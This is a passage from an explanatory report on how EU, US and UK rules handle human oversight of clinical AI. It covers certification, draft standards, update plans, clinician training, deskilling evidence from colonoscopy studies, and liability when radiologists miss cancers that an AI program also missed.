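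Lunde attributes the lack of trials to poor financial incentives, the difficulty of running a study at many hospitals, and a regulatory route that relies on comparison with older devices. These explanations are Lunde's, not the manufacturers', but they are plausible. Under the 510(k) route, a company does not generally have to test its device prospectively on people, so one that pays for a trial bears a cost its competitors avoid. A manufacturer could also argue that it would replace the software version being tested before a two-year trial ended.

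Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the recall study, and his colleagues recommend requiring human testing before authorisation or rewarding companies that keep collecting data afterwards, MedTech Dive reports. Dai also suggested that the FDA could revoke a device's clearance after five years if it still had no public clinical data, validation after sale or proof that it works in practice.

In August 2026 the FDA asked in a discussion paper whether more uncertainty about generative AI devices would be acceptable before sale if manufacturers monitored them closely afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper is not guidance and, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page, does not set out what evidence the agency will expect.

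Monitoring would be a slow way to measure how well clinicians catch the AI's errors. A hospital that reads 20,000 chest X-rays a year, with cancer on five in every 1,000, would see 100 cancers. An AI that finds 95% of them would miss five a year, so the hospital would need 20 years to collect 100 misses. An enriched test can provide that many before the first sale.

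## What certification bodies and standards check

For most clinical AI in the EU, a notified body judges whether the manufacturer's evidence is good enough for the device to go on sale. It works mainly from the manufacturer's documents, so it can examine the clinician's check only as far as those documents cover it or an assessor asks for more.

### From application to certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell a chest X-ray program as a Class IIa device. The notified body first audits the company's quality management system, which is the set of procedures the company uses to design, test and monitor its products. The auditors might confirm that the company has a procedure for usability testing and that its staff follow it. A company with a sound procedure could pass the audit even if its usability test of this program was weak.

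The notified body then examines the technical documentation, which contains the risk file, the usability file and the test results. It does not examine this documentation for every device before issuing a certificate. The MDCG summarises the sampling rules for Classes IIa and IIb, and the MDR sets a stricter rule for Class III.

| Class | Technical documentation that the notified body reads before certification |
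|---|---|
| IIa | At least one representative device in each category of devices |
| IIb (most devices) | At least one representative device in each group with a similar purpose or technology |
| III | Every device |

A company with five Class IIa imaging programs might therefore receive its certificate after the notified body has read the file for only one of them. The body samples more files in later years, but by then the other programs may already be in use. A new AI product is a likely choice for the sample, because the MDR requires notified bodies to consider how novel the technology is. The MDCG confirms that the same sampling rules will apply to documents required by the AI Act, so a program could reach hospitals before anyone outside the company has read how its human oversight is supposed to work.

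The notified body also reviews the clinical evaluation to see whether the data support the benefit the manufacturer claims. If the program is intended as a second opinion, the assessor can ask for results from radiologists who used it.

The notified body will check these devices against the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, during the MDR assessment rather than in a separate procedure, and the manufacturer will keep a single set of technical documents. According to the MDCG, an emergency triage program that needs a notified body under the MDR follows this route even though Annex III also lists triage. Most systems that are high-risk only because of Annex III need no notified body. If a hospital built its own triage tool of this kind, it would assess the tool itself.

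### The notified bodies' questions about users

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), published by the European association Team-NB and its German counterpart IG-NB, lists questions for manufacturers, several of which concern users and oversight. A slightly revised version was still current on 30 June 2026, according to Team-NB's list of position papers (2026).

| Subject | What the notified bodies ask |
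|---|---|
| Users | Has the manufacturer described their medical experience, technical knowledge and level of human oversight? |
| Workplace | Has it considered stress, shift work and frequent changes of colleagues? |
| Use errors | Has it assessed the risks, including that users overlook or misunderstand an explanation of the output? |
| Screen | Has it decided whether users need to see how reliable an output is? |
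| Usability validation | Has it assessed whether users "blindly trust the product or check the results"? |
| After sale | How will it collect information on harmful changes in behaviour and foreseeable misuse? |

The question about blind trust comes closest to addressing automation bias directly. The bodies cite the usability standard IEC 62366-1 as a whole as the basis for this question, but they cite three specific clauses for the next one, on whether users understand the results. This difference suggests that the standard has no rule aimed at over-trust.

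A manufacturer could answer yes to the question about blind trust after watching eight radiologists or asking them whether they check the results. The questionnaire sets no minimum number of AI errors for such a test and no pass mark. Its questions on clinical evaluation cover the expected benefit and the choice of outcome measures, but not whether the data come from the AI alone or from clinicians using it.

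Team-NB and IG-NB describe the questions as best practice and do not make them mandatory. They also left out the AI Act's specific requirements, which they plan to cover in a full revision.

### Grounds for refusing a certificate

An assessor must base any refusal of a certificate on a legal requirement, not only on the company having no answer to one of these questions. For the clinician's check, the most useful requirements are the MDR's duties to reduce use errors and to support the balance of benefit and risk with clinical data.

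If the company's risk file assumes that radiologists catch nine out of ten of the program's misses, but the company has never tested this, the assessor can object that the company has not shown the risk to be acceptable. This objection is stronger than a general complaint about automation bias because it concerns a figure the company itself relies on.

From August 2028, an assessor could also cite Article 14 of the AI Act. This would be easy if users had no way to override the program's output, but harder if the company had supplied an override button, a warning about automation bias and a training video, and the assessor doubted that they worked. The Act sets no threshold for how well such measures must work, so the assessor would need evidence, such as a reader study in which radiologists overlooked most of the findings that the program missed.

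Instead of refusing a certificate, the notified body can, under the MDR, ask for more tests, restrict the device to certain groups of patients or require a study after the device goes on sale. The company can also choose to narrow the intended purpose, for instance to use by specialist radiologists if junior doctors did badly in its tests. If the notified body refuses, the company may apply to another one but must disclose the refusal.

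### The shortage of bodies for the AI Act

A survey by the Austrian public health institute, GÖG (2025), covered all 53 notified bodies that were designated under the MDR, the IVDR or both. *Simplification* (2025), by the German manufacturers' association BVMed, counted 51 under the MDR and reported that almost all of them could assess medical software.

The shortage concerns the AI Act, for which these bodies may need a new designation. Team-NB warned that having too few bodies to review AI devices could "massively hinder" AI regulation (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). BVMed asked for at least 24 more months, but the 2026 amendment gave device manufacturers only 12. Team-NB now expects bottlenecks shortly before the August 2028 deadline and differences in how countries carry out the rules. BSI, a notified body, discusses a single application and assessment procedure for notified bodies in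 its position paper on the amendment (BSI, 2026).

A shortage would probably affect the review of human oversight more than most other parts of the file. An assessor can confirm in a minute that the manual mentions automation bias, but judging whether a reader study contained enough AI errors takes much longer and requires some knowledge of human factors. Team-NB adds that late standards will make assessments more complex. Without an agreed standard, each company and its assessor must work out what effective oversight means for the product.

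### The European standards for the AI Act

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards for the AI Act. The standards will give a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited them in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether each published standard accurately reflects the law before citing it.

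Work on the main standards is late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported on planned changes to the AI Act under which the high-risk rules would apply only once the necessary standards and support tools were in place. The amendment adopted in July 2026 instead set a date of 2 August 2028 for devices, so the duties could begin before every standard is ready.

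| Standard | Subject | Latest known status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published by July |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development in July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft submitted for public comment in May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development in July |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft published in August; German comment period ended on 7 October |

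The table draws on the standards bodies' pages and on *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft standard.

EN 18286, the first of the standards to appear, covers how a company organises its work on AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a harmonised standard but mentions no citation in the Official Journal. Even with a citation, the standard would mainly support Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A certificate based on it would not show that radiologists can oversee a particular program.

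### The draft on human oversight

Older articles refer to the draft on human oversight as prEN 18229-1. In February 2026, the German engineering association VDE still described a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since split it into three parts, with human oversight in Part 3. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that Part 1 now covers logging alone.

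The contents list of the draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute, shows how it approaches human oversight. The manufacturer would start from risk scenarios and consider how quickly a person has to react in each. It would then choose from three kinds of measure: review after the event, intervention when the system raises an alert, and continuous monitoring. For a chest X-ray program, an audit of signed reports would be a review after the event. Alerts are less useful here because the program cannot raise one about a tumour it has failed to detect.

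Other clauses cover overload, situations where nobody could intervene in time, and measures that the manufacturer leaves to the hospital. The clauses on those measures include limits concerning residual risk, which might stop a manufacturer from passing a serious risk to the hospital with a list of instructions. The draft also covers the functions a person needs to disregard, override or reverse an output.

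The draft standard has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The testing clause is an important addition because Laux and Ruschemeier criticize Article 14 for requiring only awareness of the bias. If the final standard keeps this clause, an assessor will be able to ask a manufacturer that uses the standard for its automation bias test without having to derive the request from general duties.

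The headings do not show whether the testing clause contains a measurable criterion, such as a maximum share of wrong outputs that users may accept. The clause is unlikely to be detailed, because both clauses on automation bias and the beginning of the next topic fit on one page, whereas the requirements for remote biometric identification take up about three. A single limit for all products is also unlikely. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as "not specific to any particular sector", and a suitable limit for a chest X-ray program would mean little for software that sorts job applications.

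The committee could still require manufacturers to set their own limit before the test, justify it and report the result with a confidence interval. That would work across sectors and give an assessor something definite to check. A separate standard for medical devices could specify how many AI errors a reader study needs.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit a requirement that people oversee a system effectively and remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. A laboratory can test whether a monitor is bright enough without knowing who will look at it, but the share of errors that radiologists catch depends on the radiologists, their workload and the images.

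Choosing the criterion is partly a policy decision because it affects how many missed cancers are tolerated, but a technical committee will make that decision. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

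### Certificates for products and for organisations

Hospitals may also meet suppliers that advertise voluntary certificates. These differ in what they examine, and none replaces the CE mark.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems. It covers matters such as an organisation's AI policy, risk assessments and internal audits, and both manufacturers and hospitals can obtain a certificate. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, according to the Portail Qualité list. Neither standard covers particular products, so a company could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and sell an X-ray program that it has never tested with radiologists. International guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was still in development in July 2026.

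BS 30440, a British standard from 2023, is closer to what a hospital needs because it covers the validation of individual healthcare AI products, including their clinical benefit, performance and safe integration into clinical work. When checking safe integration, an auditor could reasonably ask how clinicians respond to wrong outputs. But the certificate alone does not show how many errors clinicians caught, so a hospital should ask to see the test itself.

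In September 2025, the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. It covers governance, staff training, monitoring and the reporting of safety problems, and the two organisations planned a voluntary certification based on it. The certification would apply to the hospital using the AI, so a certified hospital could have excellent procedures and still buy a program whose mistakes its doctors cannot see.

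| Certificate | What it examines | Does it test clinicians' behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR certificate from a notified body | Manufacturer's quality system and the device's documentation | Only if the manufacturer's evidence includes such a test |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | No |
| BS 30440 | A healthcare AI product | It may cover the manufacturer's evidence, but it sets no minimum catch rate |
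| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | A healthcare organisation's use of AI | No, though it covers training and monitoring |

Organisational certificates have some value for oversight. A good reader study is of little help if the hospital later gives radiologists twice as many images to read, and only an assessment of the hospital could reveal that. A buyer would therefore want evidence about both the product and the department that will use it.

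### Updates approved in advance

A certificate covers the version that the notified body assessed, but manufacturers often retrain their models. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. To avoid a new assessment for every update, the manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance, and the notified body checks this plan during the first assessment. The MDCG explains that changes within the plan then don't count as a substantial modification under the AI Act or as a change to the certified device under the MDR.

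The MDCG discusses this option for systems that continue to learn after sale. Notified bodies have been wary of such systems, and Team-NB and IG-NB do not consider devices that update themselves in the field "certifiable" unless the manufacturer keeps them operating within the limits it has validated. Under a more conventional plan, the company would retrain the X-ray program each year, test it on archived images and release it only if it met a fixed standard.

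Such a plan can improve the model while making the radiologist a weaker safeguard. Suppose the old version misses 10 of every 100 cancers and radiologists catch five of those, so five patients go undiagnosed. The new version misses only six, but radiologists trust it more and catch only one of them. Five patients still go undiagnosed, even though tests on archived images would show the model finding 94 cancers instead of 90.

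For patients to benefit, the radiologists would have to catch at least two of the six remaining misses, which may well be the hardest to see. A radiologist who reads that the new version finds more cancers may also start to treat unmarked images as safer on the day the update arrives.

Current rules do not expressly require manufacturers to retest the clinician's check after a planned update. The MDCG says the change plan must clearly specify the changes and include ways to validate and manage them, but the MDCG does not mention a new test with users. An assessor could still ask for one, since the updated device must meet Article 14 and the MDCG expects manufacturers to validate human oversight. The MDCG expected EU guidance on change plans to be based partly on international guidance that was then being prepared.

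The US has a similar arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022. The FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers describe the planned changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess their effects. A manufacturer may include a test with clinicians, but the FDA does not require one in every plan. The agency's human factors guidance gives less reason to include one, since its example of the improved lesion-detection software requires no new user data.

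Testing every update with radiologists would have a drawback too, because a reader study can take months, and meanwhile hospitals would examine patients with the less accurate version. For a small correction, such as support for a new type of X-ray machine, the delay would rarely be worth it.

A change plan could instead state which updates need a new test. The company might repeat its reader study whenever the miss rate falls by a third, the program starts to miss a different kind of tumour, or the threshold for drawing a box changes. It could show the same missed cancers to radiologists using the old version and the new one. Trust may take weeks to build, so the radiologists would need to work with each version for some time before the test.

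The MDR reform could make these conditions more important. Certificates now expire after five years, so notified bodies can regularly ask for new evidence. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed replacing the expiry date with periodic reviews based on risk, and that notified bodies have suggested changes to the plan. If those reviews looked only at the model's accuracy, a maker could release several approved updates and still rely on a test of how radiologists used the first version.

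## Training clinicians and assigning responsibility in hospitals

A certificate covers the device, but the clinicians who check its output work for the hospital. EU law divides responsibility for preparing these clinicians between the manufacturer and the hospital, and lets the two decide nearly all of the details.

### Who must train whom

| Legal basis | Who must act | For whom | When it applies |
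|---|---|---|---|
| MDR, Annex I | The manufacturer states any special training that users need and, where appropriate, provides training | Users of the device | Now |
| AI Act, Article 4 | The manufacturer and the hospital support AI literacy | Their staff, and others who use AI on their behalf | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | The hospital chooses overseers with competence, training, authority and support | The people who oversee high-risk AI | From August 2028 for medical devices |

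The manufacturer influences hospital training more than the table suggests. Article 26(1) requires hospitals to take measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions (European Commission, *Article 26*). If the manufacturer of a chest X-ray program wrote in the instructions that every user must first complete a session on the tumours the program tends to miss, a hospital that let an agency doctor use it without that session would be in breach. If the instructions only described the product as "for trained professionals", any qualified radiologist could use it.

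Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The July 2026 amendment did not change this wording, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to contradict the program probably lacks the authority. "Support" could include enough time and a colleague to consult, but the Act does not define it. Paragraph 3 also leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources, so an inspector would struggle to insist on a particular staffing level.

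The Act also doesn't specify how many overseers a hospital needs. A department of 30 radiologists could name one well-trained senior colleague and argue that it had complied, even though the other 29 would sign reports that person never saw.

### The AI literacy duty after July 2026

Article 4 applies to every AI system, whatever its risk, so hospitals already have to follow it. Until July 2026, it required them to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The new version, which Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* quotes in full, requires measures to "support the development" of AI literacy and adds that employers need not guarantee any individual's level. (The Bundesnetzagentur is the German federal regulator that advises companies on the Act.)

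The Commission had proposed removing the duty from companies and hospitals altogether. The Parliament insisted on keeping it in this weaker form, Cuatrecasas reports.

Before the change, an authority could ask whether a hospital's doctors understood enough about the AI they used, but now it can ask only what the hospital did to help them understand it. The hospital must still take account of its staff's knowledge and experience, the setting and the patients affected. A short video might be enough for some staff, but showing the same one to receptionists and radiologists would be hard to defend. The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, written before the change, warned that asking staff to read the instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient", and that advice still makes sense under the new wording.

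The duty extends to people who are not employees. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025) mentions contractors and service providers, which for a hospital would include agency doctors and an outside company that reads scans overnight.

The Bundesnetzagentur recommends keeping training records, because a court or authority could treat poor AI literacy as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. A hospital may therefore need them more in a patient's lawsuit than in an inspection.

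### Hours, content, tests and time

None of these provisions specifies training hours, a syllabus, a test, refresher dates or time away from patients. Data Protection Report says that, as of May 2025, the Commission had no plans for sector-specific guidance, so hospitals should not wait for an official course for radiologists.

*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), from the think tank Interface, proposes three levels of training. The highest is for people who operate or oversee high-risk AI. They would learn to recognise malfunctions and judge when to override the system, and their employer would assess their competence at least once a year and whenever the system changed. Medical societies can supply content for their own fields, as the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has done with its curriculum on using AI.

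| What a hospital has to decide | Required by the AI Act? | Closest available advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | No | None; courses in two trials lasted 10 and 20 hours |
| Content | Only that it suits the staff and setting | Bundesnetzagentur recommends general basics first and role-specific training last |
| Test of competence | No | Interface recommends a documented assessment |
| Refreshers | No | Interface recommends yearly, or when the system changes |
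| Protected time | No, unless "support" includes it | None |

Interface advises against introducing a certificate yet, because nobody has a validated way to measure AI literacy at work. A review it cites found that the existing validated questionnaires are for students and the general public. A certificate based on an untested course could give a hospital false confidence in its staff.

### Whether training helps doctors reject wrong advice

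*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that gives hospitals reason not to rely on courses. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course, but those who received flawed advice still scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, so haste is unlikely to explain the difference.

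The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of training. The training may still have helped, since untrained doctors might have done even worse. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of the doctors and then give everyone the same flawed advice.

A companion trial has the same limitation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 60 Pakistani physicians, who had to complete at least 10 hours of AI training (Akhtar, 2025, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*). Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The trial paper concludes that doctors need AI education, but both groups had received it, so the difference measures the value of access to the model. The model alone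 scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, which suggests that the course had not taught them when to trust it.

In the later trial by Qazi and colleagues, a traffic light and an accuracy figure on the screen improved the scores of physicians who had already been trained. Better design can evidently help even after training, which fits the MDR's ranking of design above training.

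A hospital also has to decide how to test what people have learned. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. An attitude questionnaire at the end of a course would have made these participants look suitably sceptical, so counting the wrong outputs that each trainee accepts would be a better test.

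Some teachers have begun to build courses around practice. In a pilot described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot, and were more accurate afterwards. That improvement reflects the chatbot's effect, so it is still unknown whether the exercise made the students better at spotting its errors.

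The choice of training examples probably matters as much as the hours of training. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the supposed AI was right about each of the first ten images, to establish its credibility, and wrong about 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, and that the figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%. A sales demonstration in which the product never fails could build the same kind of trust.

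Doctors who see only a program's failures in training may come to trust it too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which people's trust collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. Trainers who use a set of cases full of errors should therefore also tell doctors how often the program is right in normal work.

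### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Initial training may not be enough if clinicians' skills fade while they use the AI. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises and criticises the study.

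Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the centre introduced AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
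| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Share in which the doctor found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The six-percentage-point fall in the detection rate was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), but the other differences were not. A comment in the same journal, quoted in Oncology News' *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling and warned of a "quiet erosion of fundamental skills".

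The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Zhou points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that it is unclear whether those examined without AI were chosen at random. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. But the share of men rose, and doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised the detection rate.

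The fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. It could also be regression to the mean, where unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, although that would not easily explain a fall across all the centres combined.

Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill, so they may have changed a habit instead. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. If this habit persists in examinations without AI, doctors might recover quickly once they notice it.

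A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
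|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it. But the trial does not rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a detection rate of about 23%, a fall of five points, which is nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. This group might also have improved with practice, which could hide some loss of skill.

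Another difference is that the Polish doctors alternated between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegians stopped using it completely. Doctors who expect to have the AI again soon may search less carefully when they work without it.

One small study points in the opposite direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had learned with AI went on to get better results. Six doctors are too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

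If the Polish result is right, the harm depends on how often the AI is unavailable. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of eight points. If a hospital gains eight points when the AI is on and loses six when it is off, it has to use the AI in more than 43% of colonoscopies (6 ÷ 14) for detection to rise overall. At 50%, the overall gain is only one point. This is a rough guide because the figures come from different countries. A trial at Zhou's own hospital found no benefit from AI, so any loss of skill there would be harm with no gain to offset it.

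Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that doctors in the earlier trials had become worse at working without AI, in which case the comparison would have made the AI look better than it was.

### A procedure for a hospital department

A hospital that wants more than minimal compliance has to write its own procedure. For the chest X-ray program, it could have five parts.

The hospital would first name the overseers. Every radiologist who signs reports needs training as an overseer, since nobody else will see most images before the report goes out. One senior radiologist, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should also have written authority to switch the program off for the whole department.

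The department would then set reading time according to how long radiologists take without the program. If managers add images to each list to match the faster reading, radiologists have no time left for a second look. Training also needs time on the rota. Theresa McDonnell, chief nurse executive at Duke University Health System, acknowledged in MedCity News' *How Are Healthcare Leaders Tackling Automation Bias?* that educating staff adds to the burden on a busy system, but thought it "time well worth taking".

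Before using the program on patients, each radiologist would practise on archived images, including some that the program actually misread. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice. It also recommends making an independent assessment first and looking systematically for evidence that contradicts the AI. These sessions are better for teaching than for grading, because a radiologist who finds eight of ten tumours that the program missed could have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The hospital should therefore not use one session to decide who is fit to work.

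Radiologists should also have a simple way to overrule the program without permission. If the hospital requires a written reason for overruling it, it should also require one for accepting a doubtful output. Otherwise, agreeing will become the quickest way to get through the list. For serious cases, the sepsis review suggests a diagnostic time-out, a deliberate pause when the AI's advice conflicts with what the clinician sees in the patient. A second radiologist could settle any remaining disagreements.

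The last part is a fallback for when the program is off. The screen must make the outage obvious, and the hospital needs spare capacity. In the knee-scan study, clinicians took a third less time with the program. If a radiology department saves that much time and fills all of it with more scans, it can read only about two thirds of its usual list during an outage. Regular sessions without AI would keep staff used to working without it and might protect their skills, although neither colonoscopy study tested this.

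Four hours of practice a year for 20 radiologists adds up to 80 hours, or two working weeks for one radiologist, and there is little evidence that training works. A department that has time for only one part of the training should probably choose the practice images over a lecture, since they at least show which mistakes its own staff overlook.

### Clinical-safety standards in England

The English health service regulates this stage more directly. Its DCB0129 standard covers manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy it. Under DCB0160, a hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. It must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough to use there.

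For the X-ray program, the hazard log could include the risk that a radiologist signs a normal report because the program drew no box. The hospital would have to explain how it controls that hazard in its own department, with its own staffing. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires hospitals to assign oversight to suitable people, but it does not require a written argument of this kind. DCB0160 also covers software that is not a medical device, so it applies to the scribes that the MHRA does not regulate as devices.

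Like the EU rules, DCB0160 does not specify hours of AI training or a minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch. A safety officer could list "training" as the control for automation bias without any evidence that the training works.

HTN reports that the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended an "AI readiness toolbox" for hospitals to assess themselves. Hospitals that shared their own risk controls would gain access to a collection of other hospitals' practices. The government has accepted the Commission's recommendations, according to MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), which lists stronger training and clearer responsibilities among the possible benefits for health professionals.

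### When the clinician takes the blame

A radiologist's signature makes it easy to blame someone for a missed cancer. Clinicians object that this holds them responsible for failures they could not have prevented. The Japanese test showed that a radiologist sued over a tumour the program also missed may have done no worse than most colleagues would have.

The objection has limits. A radiologist who had enough time and training but signed without looking at the image should not escape responsibility by blaming the software. If manufacturers alone were liable for mistakes, clinicians would also have less reason to check.

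The MHRA (2026) summarised 761 responses to the National Commission's call for evidence. Most respondents wanted clinicians to keep responsibility for clinical judgement, and there was strong consensus that no single person or institution should be solely accountable. One public body objected to responsibility being "implicitly pushed onto frontline clinicians". Respondents disagreed about whether the health professional, the hospital or the manufacturer should be liable when AI contributes to harm.

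American provider groups took a firmer position in their October 2026 comments on the FDA's proposal for generative AI devices. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), they argued that developers should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is persuasive for errors in the model, since no hospital can test a language model as thoroughly as its developer can, but weaker for errors that come from clinicians rushing through a reading list, which the developer cannot see. The FDA can demand better evidence from developers, but it does not decide malpractice claims, which fall mainly under state law.

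Industry partly shares this view. An industry organisation told the UK Commission that responsibility should depend on "who controls what", with shared duties where the parties have to work together. Ruben Amarasingham, chief executive of the healthcare AI company Pieces Technologies, said at the conference covered by MedCity News that vendors have a responsibility to monitor their users for automation bias. Neither would hold developers responsible for everything, but both accept that a developer's responsibility continues after the sale.

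Dividing responsibility by control gives fairly clear answers for the X-ray program in most cases.

| Why the patient's cancer went unreported | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The program missed more tumours than its instructions stated | Manufacturer |
| A green "no findings" banner discouraged a closer look | Manufacturer |
| The manufacturer described the program's typical misses, but the hospital never told its radiologists | Hospital |
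| The reading list allowed ten seconds per image | Hospital |
| The radiologist had time and training but did not look | Radiologist |
| The tumour was too faint for the program and for most radiologists | Possibly nobody |

Real cases often combine several of these causes. The UK Commission's shared-responsibility model would address this partly through contracts. When a hospital buys a product, the contract would set out which risk controls the hospital and the supplier must each provide, so that frontline staff are not left "carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as the Commission puts it. This would help a radiologist show that the hospital had promised training and never delivered it. However, a large supplier could use its bargaining power to assign most of the duties to the hospital. The Commission also wants the health departments to make sure patients can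 get redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, strengthens the patient's position against the manufacturer. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier products.

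Two of its provisions bear on human oversight. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause the harm, that mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. A manufacturer could not defend a defective X-ray program by arguing that the radiologist should have caught its error, although national law might let it recover part of the money from the hospital. Courts must also presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies to devices, a patient could argue that a program without effective oversight breaches such a requirement. The patient would first have to show what "effective" means, which the Act leaves open.

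The directive leaves negligence by doctors and hospitals to national law. It also gives little help to the patient in the last row of the table. A program may not be defective for missing a cancer if its instructions clearly state that it misses a third of them. The radiologist may also have a good defence, because most colleagues would have overlooked the same tumour, so the patient could lose against both the manufacturer and the radiologist. A no-fault scheme, in which a public fund compensates injured patients regardless of blame, would be a more reliable remedy for that patient, but it would not by itself give anyone a reason to improve the check.

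## Monitoring over-reliance once the system is in use

Tests before sale and training before first use cannot show how clinicians will treat an AI system after two years of use. EU law requires the manufacturer to keep collecting data on a device for as long as it is in use, and from August 2028 the AI Act will also require hospitals to monitor high-risk devices. Neither law expressly requires anyone to count how often clinicians accept wrong output.

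### The manufacturer's duties under the MDR

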